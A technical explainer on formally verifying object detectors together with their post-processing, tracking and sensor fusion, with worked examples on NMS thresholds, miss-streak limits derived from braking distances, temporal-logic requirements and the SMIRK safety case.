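# Verifying object detectors with their post-processing, tracking and sensor fusion

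## The stages between a camera frame and a decision

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain classes in an image, such as pedestrians or cars, and marking where each one is. Driver-assistance systems, delivery robots and drones all depend on it. The detector, today usually a neural network, outputs boxes (rectangles on the image), each with class scores for its contents and a confidence score. It proposes hundreds or thousands of overlapping boxes per image, most of them redundant or wrong. A chain of further programs reduces these to a short list of objects with positions and velocities, and a planner uses that list to choose a motion.

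Verifying such a chain means producing evidence that it meets a stated requirement. The requirement usually concerns an object over time. For example, the car must register a crossing pedestrian early enough to brake. But the strongest mathematical tools for neural networks deal with a single image. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in verifying detectors, and understanding it requires knowing what happens to a box after it leaves the network.

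Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot's software as a graph of components that run at different rates. In their example of a quadrotor drone, the detector and the tracker handle about 30 frames a second, the trajectory planner runs at about 10 updates a second and the flight controller at about 200. Between camera and planner the usual order is this:

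| Stage | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | One camera frame | Raw output: all candidate boxes with their scores |
| Confidence threshold | Raw output | The candidates that score high enough |
| Non-maximum suppression | Those candidates | Ideally, one box per object |
| Tracker | The boxes for this frame, plus tracks from earlier frames | Updated tracks with position, velocity and identity |
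| Sensor fusion | Data, detections or tracks from several sensors | One estimate of the surroundings |
| Planner | That estimate and the machine's goal | A trajectory for the controllers |

### From raw output to a few boxes

A detection, as Gammelli and colleagues define it, consists of a box (centre, width and height), a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network's design fixes the number of candidate detections in the raw output, regardless of the scene. The original YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a detector that processes an image in a single pass, divides the image into 7 by 7 cells and predicts two boxes per cell, so it outputs 98 boxes even for an empty street. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-down YOLOv2 with 13 by 13 cells and five boxes per cell, which produces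 845 candidates for an image only 52 pixels wide. Three-dimensional detectors attach more numbers to each candidate. In *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026), each candidate has a centre, size, heading, class, score and velocity over the ground.

A detector produces several candidate boxes for every real object. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) attributes this to detectors scoring each box independently and giving almost the same score to boxes that cover almost the same pixels. Training reinforces this because boxes slightly off the true position also count as correct examples.

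Post-processing removes the surplus. In YOLO11, according to *Tracking Feral Horses in Aerial Video Using Oriented Bounding Boxes* (2026), the software first drops every candidate whose score falls below the confidence threshold and then runs non-maximum suppression (NMS) on the remainder. NMS needs a measure of how much two boxes overlap, and the usual one is intersection over union:

IoU(A, B) = (area that A and B share) / (total area that A and B cover together)

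IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Standard NMS is greedy. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class whose IoU with the kept box exceeds the NMS threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The following example has three boxes of the same class, a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an NMS threshold of 0.45.

1. Box C scores 0.24. That is below 0.25, so C drops out before NMS begins.
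2. Box A has corners (0,0) and (100,100) and scores 0.90. Box B has corners (10,0) and (110,100) and scores 0.80. A scores higher, so NMS keeps A.
3. A and B share a strip 90 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 9,000. Each box has an area of 10,000, so together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 9,000 = 11,000. The IoU is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82.
4. Since 0.82 exceeds 0.45, NMS deletes B. Nothing remains, and the output is A alone.

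If B's score rises to 0.91 and nothing else changes, NMS keeps B and deletes A, and the reported box jumps 10 pixels to the right. If A scored 0.900 and B 0.899, raising B's score by 0.002 would have the same effect. If box C's score were 0.02 higher, C would pass the confidence threshold and, if it did not overlap A, add an object to the list. The network's scores vary continuously with the image, but the output of post-processing can jump when the order of two scores changes or a score crosses the threshold.

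NMS also uses only boxes and scores, not the image, so it treats two boxes on one pedestrian the same way as two pedestrians side by side. With an IoU threshold of 0.45, two people with equal boxes 100 pixels wide come out as one if the boxes are offset sideways by less than about 38 pixels. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2015) explain in *A Convnet for Non-Maximum Suppression* that any fixed threshold is a compromise, because a high one leaves duplicates and a low one merges separate objects.

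Some recent detectors can run without NMS. YOLOv10 removed it at test time, which slightly reduced accuracy according to *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), and *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) covers models that can run with or without it. Anyone verifying a detector has to establish which mode the deployed machine uses, because a proof about one mode does not apply to the other.

### From boxes to objects that persist

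A tracker links detections of the same object across frames into a track, which holds an estimate of the object's position and velocity. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) introduced SORT, a simple tracker of this kind. For each new frame, SORT predicts the position of every tracked box, assuming constant velocity. It matches predicted boxes to new detections by IoU and rejects pairs that overlap too little. It updates each matched track with its detection and leaves each unmatched track at its predicted position. An unmatched detection starts a new track, which must collect further matches during a probation period. SORT deletes any track that goes unmatched for too long. The other trackers compared in the review *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) all build on SORT.

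A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements, does the predicting and updating. For each quantity, it stores a best estimate and a variance, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. Between measurements, the estimate changes according to the motion model, and the noise in that model adds to the variance. When a measurement arrives, the filter shifts the estimate part of the way towards it. In the simplest case, the fraction is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and measurement's variances. For example, if a track predicts a box centre at 50 pixels with variance 4, and the switch from A to B puts the measured centre at 60 with variance 8, the fraction is 4/12. The estimate therefore moves only a third of the way to the measurement, to 53.3, and its variance falls to 2.7.

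A tracker can smooth a detector's output but does little for a weak detector. When Bewley and colleagues kept the SORT tracker fixed and replaced an older pedestrian detector with a neural network, the tracking accuracy score on their validation videos rose from 15.1 to 34.0. The maximum score is 100, with deductions for misses, false alarms and swapped identities. Even with the neural network, they passed only detections scoring above 50% to the tracker.

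Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Cameras measure an object's direction accurately but its distance poorly, while radar measures distance accurately but sideways position less well. Gammelli and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which combines raw measurements, from mid-level fusion of learned features and late fusion of detections or tracks. Fusion can therefore happen before the detector, inside it or after the tracker, and its position affects how far a proof about the camera network applies to the full system. For example, a proof about a camera-only network does not cover a version that takes in radar features partway through.

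The planner receives only the resulting list of objects, not the boxes, scores or thresholds used to produce it, and outputs a trajectory. It updates 10 times a second while the camera produces 30 frames, so it reads roughly every third version of the list.

### What it means to verify a network around one image

Much of the work on verifying neural networks concerns classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image. The usual question there is local robustness. Take an image x₀ of class c that the network classifies correctly, and a small number ε. The perturbation set is the set of altered images over which the property has to hold, in this case every image x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε. Write f_k(x) for the network's score for class k. The network is robust around x₀ if

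f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every other class k and every x in the perturbation set.

One benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools, uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and an ε of 1/255, which lets each colour value change by one brightness step up or down. Each image has 3,072 values, so the perturbation set contains up to 3^3072 distinct digital images, too many to test one by one.

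A sound verifier, one that never reports a property as proven when it is false, checks the whole set of altered images at once. Many of the tools in the contest start with the range of each pixel and calculate bounds on the values in each successive layer of the network. They make these bounds wide enough that the final region is certain to contain every possible output. If no point in that region gives another class the highest score, the property holds. If some point does, the property may still hold, because the region is larger than the true set of outputs. The tool can then split the problem into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each. A query ends with a proof, a counterexample (a specific altered image that breaks the property) or no answer.

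The calculation takes a lot of computing time. The VNN-COMP organisers' report says that, for one benchmark, 2,994 of 60,000 queries on six small classifiers trained for certifiable robustness had no answer within the limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Even when a verification method is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its problems contain planted counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find. In the 2026 contest, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances of the main track and had one wrong result or missing counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Anyone relying on a proof therefore has reason to check which tool produced it and how that tool has performed on problems with known answers.

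A **probabilistic guarantee** limits the probability of failure, at a stated confidence, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The simplest way to get one is to test the network on 3,000 images drawn independently from, say, a car's daylight driving. If it handles all of them correctly, its failure rate on such images is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because a network with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time. The verification tool NNV includes a more refined technique, conformal prediction, which scales to larger networks than its exact methods do. The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change, for instance at night, or when an attacker picks the worst image. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1 failure in 1,000 frames can still mean a failure about every 33 seconds.

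A **test** runs the network on chosen inputs. One failure shows that the network violates the property, but finding no failures gives no bound on the failure rate unless the inputs came from a known distribution. A tool's output can obscure this limit. SobolBox, another contest entry, samples inputs and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has found stay clear of a violation. Its author describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound".

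A robustness query for a detector must specify the stage at which the property applies. For the small YOLO network, the VNN-COMP property requires that, for every altered image, at least one box still predicts the same object with confidence above a preset value. This property applies to the raw output, before NMS. The perturbation sets are also small compared with the changes between frames. MetaRoom, a competition benchmark on camera movement, covers shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car at 10 metres per second moves 33 centimetres from one frame to the next.

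### What later stages do to a frame error

Later stages reduce or remove many of the errors a detector makes on single frames. The Kalman filter reduced the 10-pixel jump to about 3 pixels. The tracker in *1st Place Solutions for Waymo Open Dataset Challenges* (2020) deletes a track only when the number of frames since its last match exceeds a set maximum, so an object that the detector misses once stays on the list at its predicted position. If a verifier finds an altered image in which the detector misses an object, it has therefore found a fault in the detector that may not affect the machine's behaviour.

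Later stages can also prolong an error. Bewley and colleagues set SORT to delete a track after a single frame without a match. When the detector finds the object again, SORT creates a new track with a new identity and zero velocity, and probation starts over. One missed detection can therefore leave the planner without a confirmed object for several frames. The number of frames depends on the tracker's confirmation count (the matched detections a new track needs before the tracker reports it) and its retention age (the frames without a match after which the tracker deletes a track). A proof about the detector alone doesn't account for either setting. The same settings can also keep a false box on the list, because once it has become a track, it stays there until the retention age runs out.

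The effect occurs in working systems. *A Real-Time Diminished Reality Approach to Privacy in MR Collaboration* (2025) describes a mixed-reality system that hides private objects from other people's view. If something briefly blocks a hidden object, the tracker often loses it, and the object becomes visible to others again. In the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, the software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact but discarded her motion history each time it reclassified her.

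## Writing the requirement: what counts as a failure, and at which stage

A requirement to detect every pedestrian would not have caught the fault in the Tempe car, which detected the pedestrian but kept reclassifying her. A usable requirement must define the failure precisely and name the stage whose output it applies to. Existing formal definitions for detectors start with a single image.

### Failures in a single frame

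Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, turned three kinds of attack on a detector into conditions that a verification tool can check. An image contains o_g real objects G₁, G₂, …, each with a true box and a class c. The detector outputs o_d boxes D₁, D₂, …, each with a class. A box matches an object when their IoU exceeds a threshold τ, often 0.5. In the conditions below, ∃ means "there is at least one", ∀ means "for every" and ∨ means "or".

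- Misdetection: (o_g > o_d) ∨ ∃i ∀j: IoU(G_i, D_j) < τ. The detector outputs fewer boxes than there are objects, or some object has no box that overlaps it enough.
- Misclassification: (o_g > o_d) ∨ ∃i ∀j: (IoU(G_i, D_j) < τ ∨ c(G_i) ≠ c(D_j)). The detector outputs too few boxes, or some object has no box that both overlaps it enough and has the right class.
- Overdetection: (o_d > o_g) ∨ ∃j ∀i: (IoU(D_j, G_i) < τ ∨ c(G_i) ≠ c(D_j)). The detector outputs too many boxes, or some box matches no real object of its class.

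A detector is robust to one of these failures around an image x₀ if the failure does not occur on any image x with |x − x₀| < ε. Every misdetection is also a misclassification, so a proof that rules out misclassification also rules out misdetection.

The conditions do not require each object to have its own box. Suppose two pedestrians have equal true boxes 100 pixels wide, offset sideways by 30 pixels, and NMS leaves one box, exactly on the first pedestrian. Its IoU with the second pedestrian's true box is 70/130, or 0.54, so it matches both. If the detector also puts a false box on a lamp post, there are two boxes for two objects, and neither misdetection nor misclassification applies. Overdetection applies because of the lamp post, but no condition flags the pedestrian who has no box. A requirement for crowded scenes should add that no box may match two objects.

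Elboher and colleagues' proofs cover only images with one object and networks that output one box. In that case, overdetection and misdetection are the same failure. The proofs also leave out post-processing, so proving that an object survives NMS requires a different formulation.

All three conditions refer to one image, so a single missed frame counts the same as the fiftieth miss in a row. They also don't account for distance. A box that is 10% too short has an IoU of 0.9 with the true box and passes easily, but a single-camera system that estimates distance from the height of the box would place a pedestrian who is 40 m away at 44.4 m. At 50 km/h the car covers the extra 4.4 m in about 0.3 s, or three frames at 10 frames a second.

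The conditions also don't reflect what the machine would do with the error. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The paper shows two boxes on a real pedestrian, with IoUs of 0.3 and 0.4, which count as false positives at a threshold of 0.5. If that pedestrian were in the car's path, braking would be correct. Similarly, a missed pedestrian behind a fence counts the same as a missed pedestrian in the car's lane.

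### From a stopping distance to a number of frames

A requirement on the whole chain starts from the hazard. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s) and can brake at 6 m/s². A pedestrian comes into the camera's view 40 m ahead, and the chain processes 10 frames a second. The brakes act 0.3 s after the tracker reports the pedestrian.

1. The braking distance is v²/2a = 13.89²/12 = 16.08 m.
2. During the 0.3 s of latency the car travels 0.3 × 13.89 = 4.17 m.
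3. That leaves 40 − 16.08 − 4.17 = 19.75 m in which to confirm a track.
4. The car covers 19.75 m in 1.42 s, which is 14 frames.

The tracker therefore has to report the pedestrian by the 14th frame. A report at the 14th frame leaves no gap between the stopped car and the pedestrian. To leave a gap of 2 m, the tracker would have to report the pedestrian by the 12th.

The longest miss streak the car can tolerate depends on the tracker. Suppose the tracker's confirmation count is 3 and it drops an unconfirmed track at the first frame without a match, so the three detections have to be consecutive. The worst time for a miss streak to begin is right after the second detection, because both detections are then wasted. Two wasted detections, m misses and three new detections have to fit into 14 frames, so 2 + m + 3 ≤ 14 and m is at most 9. With N frames and confirmation count C, the longest tolerable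 single streak is N − 2C + 1.

That sounds generous, but small changes in the assumptions remove most of it:

| Case | Braking distance | Distance left to confirm | Frames | Longest single miss streak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, 6 m/s², in view at 40 m | 16.1 m | 19.8 m | 14 | 9 |
| Speed 60 km/h | 23.1 m | 11.9 m | 7 | 2 |
| Braking at 4 m/s² (wet road) | 24.1 m | 11.7 m | 8 | 3 |
| In view at 30 m | 16.1 m | 9.8 m | 7 | 2 |

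Driving 20% faster halves the number of frames and cuts the tolerable streak from nine to two. A requirement that gives a streak length is hard to judge unless it also gives the speed, road condition and sight distance it is based on.

A limit on streak length isn't enough by itself either. If the detector finds the pedestrian twice, misses once and repeats that pattern, the longest streak is one frame, yet this tracker never confirms the track. The requirement also needs a limit on the total number of misses. With at most 3 misses in 14 frames, the 11 or more detections fall into at most four runs, so at least one run has three detections or more. With 4 misses, there can be five runs of two, and the tracker fails. (Trackers that use an M-of-N rule, which allows gaps between the detections, lead to different limits.)

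For the first case in the table, the tracker must report a confirmed track within 14 frames of the pedestrian coming into view. The detector meets its requirement if it misses the pedestrian in at most 3 of those frames, or if all its misses fall in one streak of at most 9 frames. These limits apply to the boxes that remain after post-processing, because the tracker receives no others. Proving that the raw output contains a good box therefore does not show that the detector meets them.

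Once the tracker has confirmed the track, the retention age limits how many frames in a row the detector can miss the pedestrian. At SORT's setting of one frame, any miss before the car begins to brake means the tracker must confirm the pedestrian again, with fewer frames left.

### Requirements that a program can check

Even a carefully worded requirement can be ambiguous. It may not be clear whether "within 14 frames" includes the first frame, or what makes a track match a pedestrian. Writing the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about change over time, forces the author to settle such points.

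Signal Temporal Logic, a common choice for control systems, describes signals such as speed and cannot directly express requirements on a detector's output. Dokhanchi and colleagues developed Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) for this purpose in 2018. A TQTL formula can pick out an object in one frame and compare its class or score with those in a later frame, but it cannot express overlap or other spatial relations. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which adds these relations.

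An STPL formula applies to a recorded stream of frames in which every object has an identity, a class, a score and a box. One of their requirements is that each new object must still exist in the next two frames:

□ ∀Id₁@x. ( new(Id₁) ⇒ □( (τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃Id₂. (Id₁ = Id₂) ) )

The symbol □ means "in this frame and every later one", and ∀Id₁@x means "for every object Id₁ in the current frame, and call this frame x". In this formula τ is time, not the IoU threshold, so τ − x is the time in seconds since frame x. F − x is the number of frames since then, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then". "New" abbreviates a subformula that is true when no object in the previous frame had this identity.

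The formula requires that if an object in any frame was absent from the previous frame, every following frame within two frames and one second contains an object with the same identity.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this formula on six frames from KITTI, a public driving dataset, using the output of a detector called SqueezeDet and identities they assigned by hand. The stream violates the formula more than once, for different reasons. In the first frame, a pedestrian on the right of the image has identity 4. In the second frame, the box has hardly moved (its IoU with the first is 0.68), but its identity is now 3. The detector found the person both times, and the formula fails because the identity changed. In the fourth frame, the same area holds a pedestrian box with a score of 0.76 and another new identity, and the last two frames have no box there. Someone therefore has to look at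 the data to find which stage caused a violation.

Another of their requirements, written with the Tempe crash in mind, is that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. The same six frames also violate this requirement, because one object is labelled a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. They suggest that a developer who finds this too strict could require the right class in at least four frames out of five.

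Another requirement is that an object's score must not drop by more than 10% within two seconds, unless the frame rate falls below 10 frames a second during the first second. The requirement therefore assumes a minimum frame rate, and a drop in score is not a violation when that assumption fails. The cyclist's score falls from 0.75 to 0.57 between the first two frames, so post-processing with a confidence threshold of 0.6 would have deleted the box.

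These formulas have a serious blind spot. They range over objects in the stream, and a pedestrian whom the detector never finds is not in the stream. Hekmatnejad and colleagues state the assumption openly: for these examples, the detector always detects objects. To express the braking requirement, the stream has to include reference labels for the real pedestrians alongside the tracker's output, which the logic permits. With p for a labelled pedestrian and t for a confirmed track, it could take this form:

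□ ∀p@x. ( enters(p) ⇒ ◇( F − x ≤ 13 ∧ ∃t. matches(t, p) ) )

The diamond ◇ means "in this frame or some later one". In words, the requirement is that whenever a labelled pedestrian comes into view, a confirmed track matches that pedestrian no more than 13 frames later. The number is 13 because the frame in which the pedestrian appears counts as zero. Whoever writes the requirement would have to define "enters" and "matches", including the overlap or distance that makes a match. The labels also need checking, since the STPL tool found inconsistent labels in KITTI.

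A program that evaluates such a formula on a stream is called a monitor. The STPL tool works offline, on recordings. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built *PerceMon*, a monitor that evaluates TQTL formulas, extended with spatial operators, while the system runs, and connected it to the CARLA driving simulator and to ROS, a software framework that passes data between a robot's components. No efficient general method is known for monitoring arbitrary STPL formulas, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identified a restricted set that a program can check in polynomial time. A monitor's result holds only for the frames in the stream it evaluated.

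### A published limit on misses in consecutive frames

The SMIRK safety case contains the kind of requirement that the braking example calls for. SMIRK operates on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detection network checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK brakes if the image passes this check and a few plausibility rules.

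Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian could kill, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. This is why the requirements limit false positives as tightly as they do. The team adapted most of them from an earlier set for pedestrian detection at crossings. The results below come from 208,884 simulated images that the developers of the network had not used:

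| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Two further requirements are a position error of at most 50 cm and a processing speed of at least 10 frames a second. The largest position error on these images was 12.8 cm. A limit in centimetres is more useful to a planner than a limit on IoU.

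The requirement on consecutive frames appears in two versions. In the list of requirements, 99% of sequences of five consecutive images must contain no pedestrian whom the system misses in more than 20% of the frames, so at most 1% of sequences may have two or more misses. In the test results, the limit is 3%. With the anomaly detector switched on, 3,499 of 152,090 sequences (2.3%) had two or more misses, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The pedestrian detector alone meets both. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but for this one the conclusion depends on which limit applies.

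The failure counts here also depend on the stage. The detector alone has too many false positives, and the anomaly detector brings them well under the limit. But it also rejects real pedestrians, which raises the number of misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. Using the 0.13% as evidence for the complete system would understate the rate of bad windows by a factor of almost 18. In the running system, an object stays rejected once the anomaly detector has rejected it, so one wrong rejection causes a miss streak that lasts for the rest of the encounter. All these figures are for a confidence threshold of 0.448.

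If every window met the limit of one miss in five, misses would be at least five frames apart, and the tracker from the braking example would confirm the pedestrian by the sixth frame at the latest. That is well inside the 14 frames available at 50 km/h and just inside the 7 available at 60 km/h. But the requirement only limits the share of bad windows. If all pedestrians are in view for equally long, a detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame and always finds the other ninety-nine meets the 99% limit, but the car never brakes for the one it misses. A limit on the longest miss streak for each pedestrian would be a sensible addition because it would catch this case.

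The scripts that generated SMIRK's images also keep the car stationary while the pedestrians move. The window percentages therefore apply to a parked car and leave out the changes in apparent size and viewpoint that a moving car's camera would record during an approach. The requirement mentions a 10-frames-a-second video feed but not whether the car is moving.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough. A detector that misses pedestrians is a typical case. The older ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. SOTIF was a draft when the SMIRK team applied it, and ISO published it in 2022.

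Under SOTIF, the developer specifies the function, analyses the risks and looks for the conditions that trigger them. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer changes the function. The developer then verifies the function on known hazardous scenarios and validates it by searching for unknown ones. As Borg and colleagues describe it, SOTIF leaves the organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient. The numbers in the requirement, such as 14 frames or one miss in five, have to come from the developer's own hazard analysis.

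SOTIF excludes deliberate attacks, but the conditions in Elboher and colleagues' work describe an attacker who changes each pixel slightly. A team that uses a proof of these conditions in a SOTIF argument therefore has to explain why the perturbation set also represents ordinary variation, such as sensor noise or a change in brightness.

AMLAS, from the University of York, is guidance for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. The fifth of its six stages covers verification of the trained model by testing or formal methods. In the sixth, the developer integrates the model into the system and checks the system's safety requirements. A proof about one frame fits the fifth stage, but a limit on the time to a confirmed track belongs in the sixth because it depends on the tracker.

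Three newer documents deal more directly with neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods for assessing their robustness, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers machine learning in aviation. Anyone who claims conformity with any of them should give the edition and clause, and state whether the evidence concerns the raw output, the boxes after post-processing or the tracker's list.

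## Choosing and fixing the thresholds and the suppression rule

The braking example allows 3 missed frames in 14, counted on the boxes that remain after post-processing. Whether a detector meets that limit depends on the network and a few settings outside it, mainly the confidence and NMS thresholds. Borg and colleagues' results for SMIRK all hold for a confidence threshold of 0.448. If someone raises that threshold to 0.6 after the tests, every box that scores between the two values disappears, and the measured miss rate no longer applies.

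A team therefore has to fix these settings before verification begins, and choose them on different images from those in the final test, because a threshold chosen for doing well on one set of images will usually do a little worse on others. In *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents, the team tries several thresholds for each trained model on validation images, then applies the best one unchanged to the test images. With video, the two sets have to come from separate stretches of footage. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) splits its orchard videos by time so that frames next to the test footage cannot influence the settings.

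Settings can also change without any change to the network. YOLO26, a detector family from early 2026, has two heads (final parts of the network that output the boxes), only one of which needs NMS afterwards. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the NMS-free head as the default. According to Ultralytics' *New Release* notice, version 8.4.142 of the software library uses the head with NMS by default. A program that loads the same weights and leaves this option unset can therefore switch heads after a library update.

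The target hardware can also affect which head runs. The Ultralytics documentation lists several export formats for small devices, including NCNN and Edge TPU, that fall back to the head with NMS when they cannot run the head without it. The shape of the exported output does not show which head is running, because both can return 300 rows of six numbers. Vina notes in *Why Ultralytics YOLO26 removes NMS and how that changes deployment* that runtimes (the programs that execute a network on particular hardware) handle NMS differently. The record of a verified detector should therefore give the weights, the head, both thresholds, the maximum number of boxes, the library version, and the format and numerical precision in which the network runs.

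### Misses against false alarms

Suppose a set of test images contains five pedestrians, and the detector has eight boxes left after NMS. Five are on the pedestrians and score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.20. The other three are on lamp posts and shadows and score 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds.

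| Confidence threshold | Pedestrians found | Missed | False boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Raising the score threshold never reduces the number of misses and never adds a false box. Applying the threshold before or after greedy NMS leaves the same list, because a box can only delete boxes that score lower than itself.

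The best row depends on how much each kind of error matters. With TP for correct boxes, FP for false boxes and FN for missed objects, the F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). It weights both errors equally and is highest at a threshold of 0.50. The F2 score, 5TP/(5TP + FP + 4FN), weights a miss four times as heavily as a false box and is highest at 0.10. *RipBench* uses F2 to pick its thresholds.

The weights on misses and false alarms should come from the vehicle's hazard analysis. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) treats misses as the safety concern for a self-driving car, but counts false alarms as the more serious error for driver-assistance systems like SMIRK. The same network could reasonably run at a threshold of 0.10 in one car and 0.85 in another, and each configuration would need its own verification.

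A single threshold for all classes is often a poor choice. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) combined misses, false boxes and loosely fitting boxes into one error score and looked for the threshold that minimises it. The best threshold varied significantly between classes and between detectors. A simple video detector was more accurate with a separate threshold for each class than with one threshold for all of them. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020), a later paper on the same measure, also found that performance is sensitive to the threshold.

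A score is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.5 does not mean that half the boxes with that score are correct. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a reconnaissance robot, proposes grouping the boxes by score and comparing each group's scores with the share of its boxes that are correct.

### Why mean average precision is not enough

Papers usually report a detector's accuracy as mean average precision (mAP). Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold falls. In the usual version, the precision at each recall is the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. In the example above, each pedestrian found adds a fifth to the recall. The precisions for the five steps are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.625, so AP is 4.225/5, or 0.845.

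mAP is the mean of AP over all classes, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines it. The version that goes with COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

AP depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example would leave AP at 0.845. But the best box would then score 0.475, so at a confidence threshold of 0.5 the detector would report nothing. A good AP can also come from a range of thresholds that nobody would use.

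The detector with the highest mAP may not perform best at a fixed confidence threshold. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), YOLO11n had the highest mAP but produced 920 false boxes at a threshold of 0.05. YOLOv10n had the best F1 score at that threshold, with 1,445 apples found, 66 missed and 745 false boxes. These counts come from one validation set at a very low threshold, so the order might change again at 0.5. mAP helps a developer decide which network to develop further, but verification needs counts of misses and false boxes at the threshold the machine will use.

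### Two pedestrians who overlap

Two equal boxes of width w, offset sideways by d, have an IoU of (w − d)/(w + d). With an NMS threshold of t, the lower-scoring box disappears when

d < w(1 − t)/(1 + t)

For boxes 100 pixels wide, that distance is 54 pixels at a threshold of 0.3, 33 pixels at 0.5 and 18 pixels at 0.7.

Hosang and colleagues point out that, in a crowd, the same NMS threshold may have to be low enough to delete a duplicate box and high enough to keep a neighbouring object's box. Suppose two pedestrians are 30 pixels apart in the image, and the detector puts a duplicate box 35 pixels from one of them, on the side away from the other. The two pedestrians' boxes have an IoU of 0.54, and the duplicate's IoU with the correct box is 0.48. No threshold gives the right result here, because keeping both pedestrians takes a value of at least 0.54 and deleting the duplicate takes one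 below 0.48.

If suppression leaves a duplicate box, the tracker may start a false track. If it deletes the box of a pedestrian who is close to another, the result is an object disappearance that lasts for as long as the two people stay close together in the image. When a couple cross the road side by side, one of them can be missing from the list for the whole crossing. The car would still brake for the other one, but if they separate, the situation becomes dangerous because the tracker has to confirm the missing pedestrian from scratch with fewer frames left.

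### Enclosing the candidates instead of deleting them

Cheng replaces NMS with a rule called non-max-inclusion, which enlarges the surviving box to cover the others. The paper applies it to PIXOR, a network that finds cars in laser-scanner data seen from above. The steps are:

1. Delete every box that scores below the confidence threshold, and sort the rest from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Take the highest-scoring box off the list and start a group with it.
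3. Move every remaining box that has a high IoU with it into the group.
4. Output one box that contains every box in the group.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

These groups are the same ones NMS forms, so the number of output boxes doesn't change. Boxes A and B in the first worked example, which lay 10 pixels apart, become a single box from (0,0) to (110,100) whichever scores higher, so the 10-pixel jump disappears.

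Non-max-inclusion helps verification because every candidate above the confidence threshold lies inside some output box. If a proof about the raw output shows that at least one such candidate covers the car ahead, then an output box covers it too. NMS doesn't guarantee this, because it can delete that candidate in favour of one that scores slightly higher but is in the wrong place.

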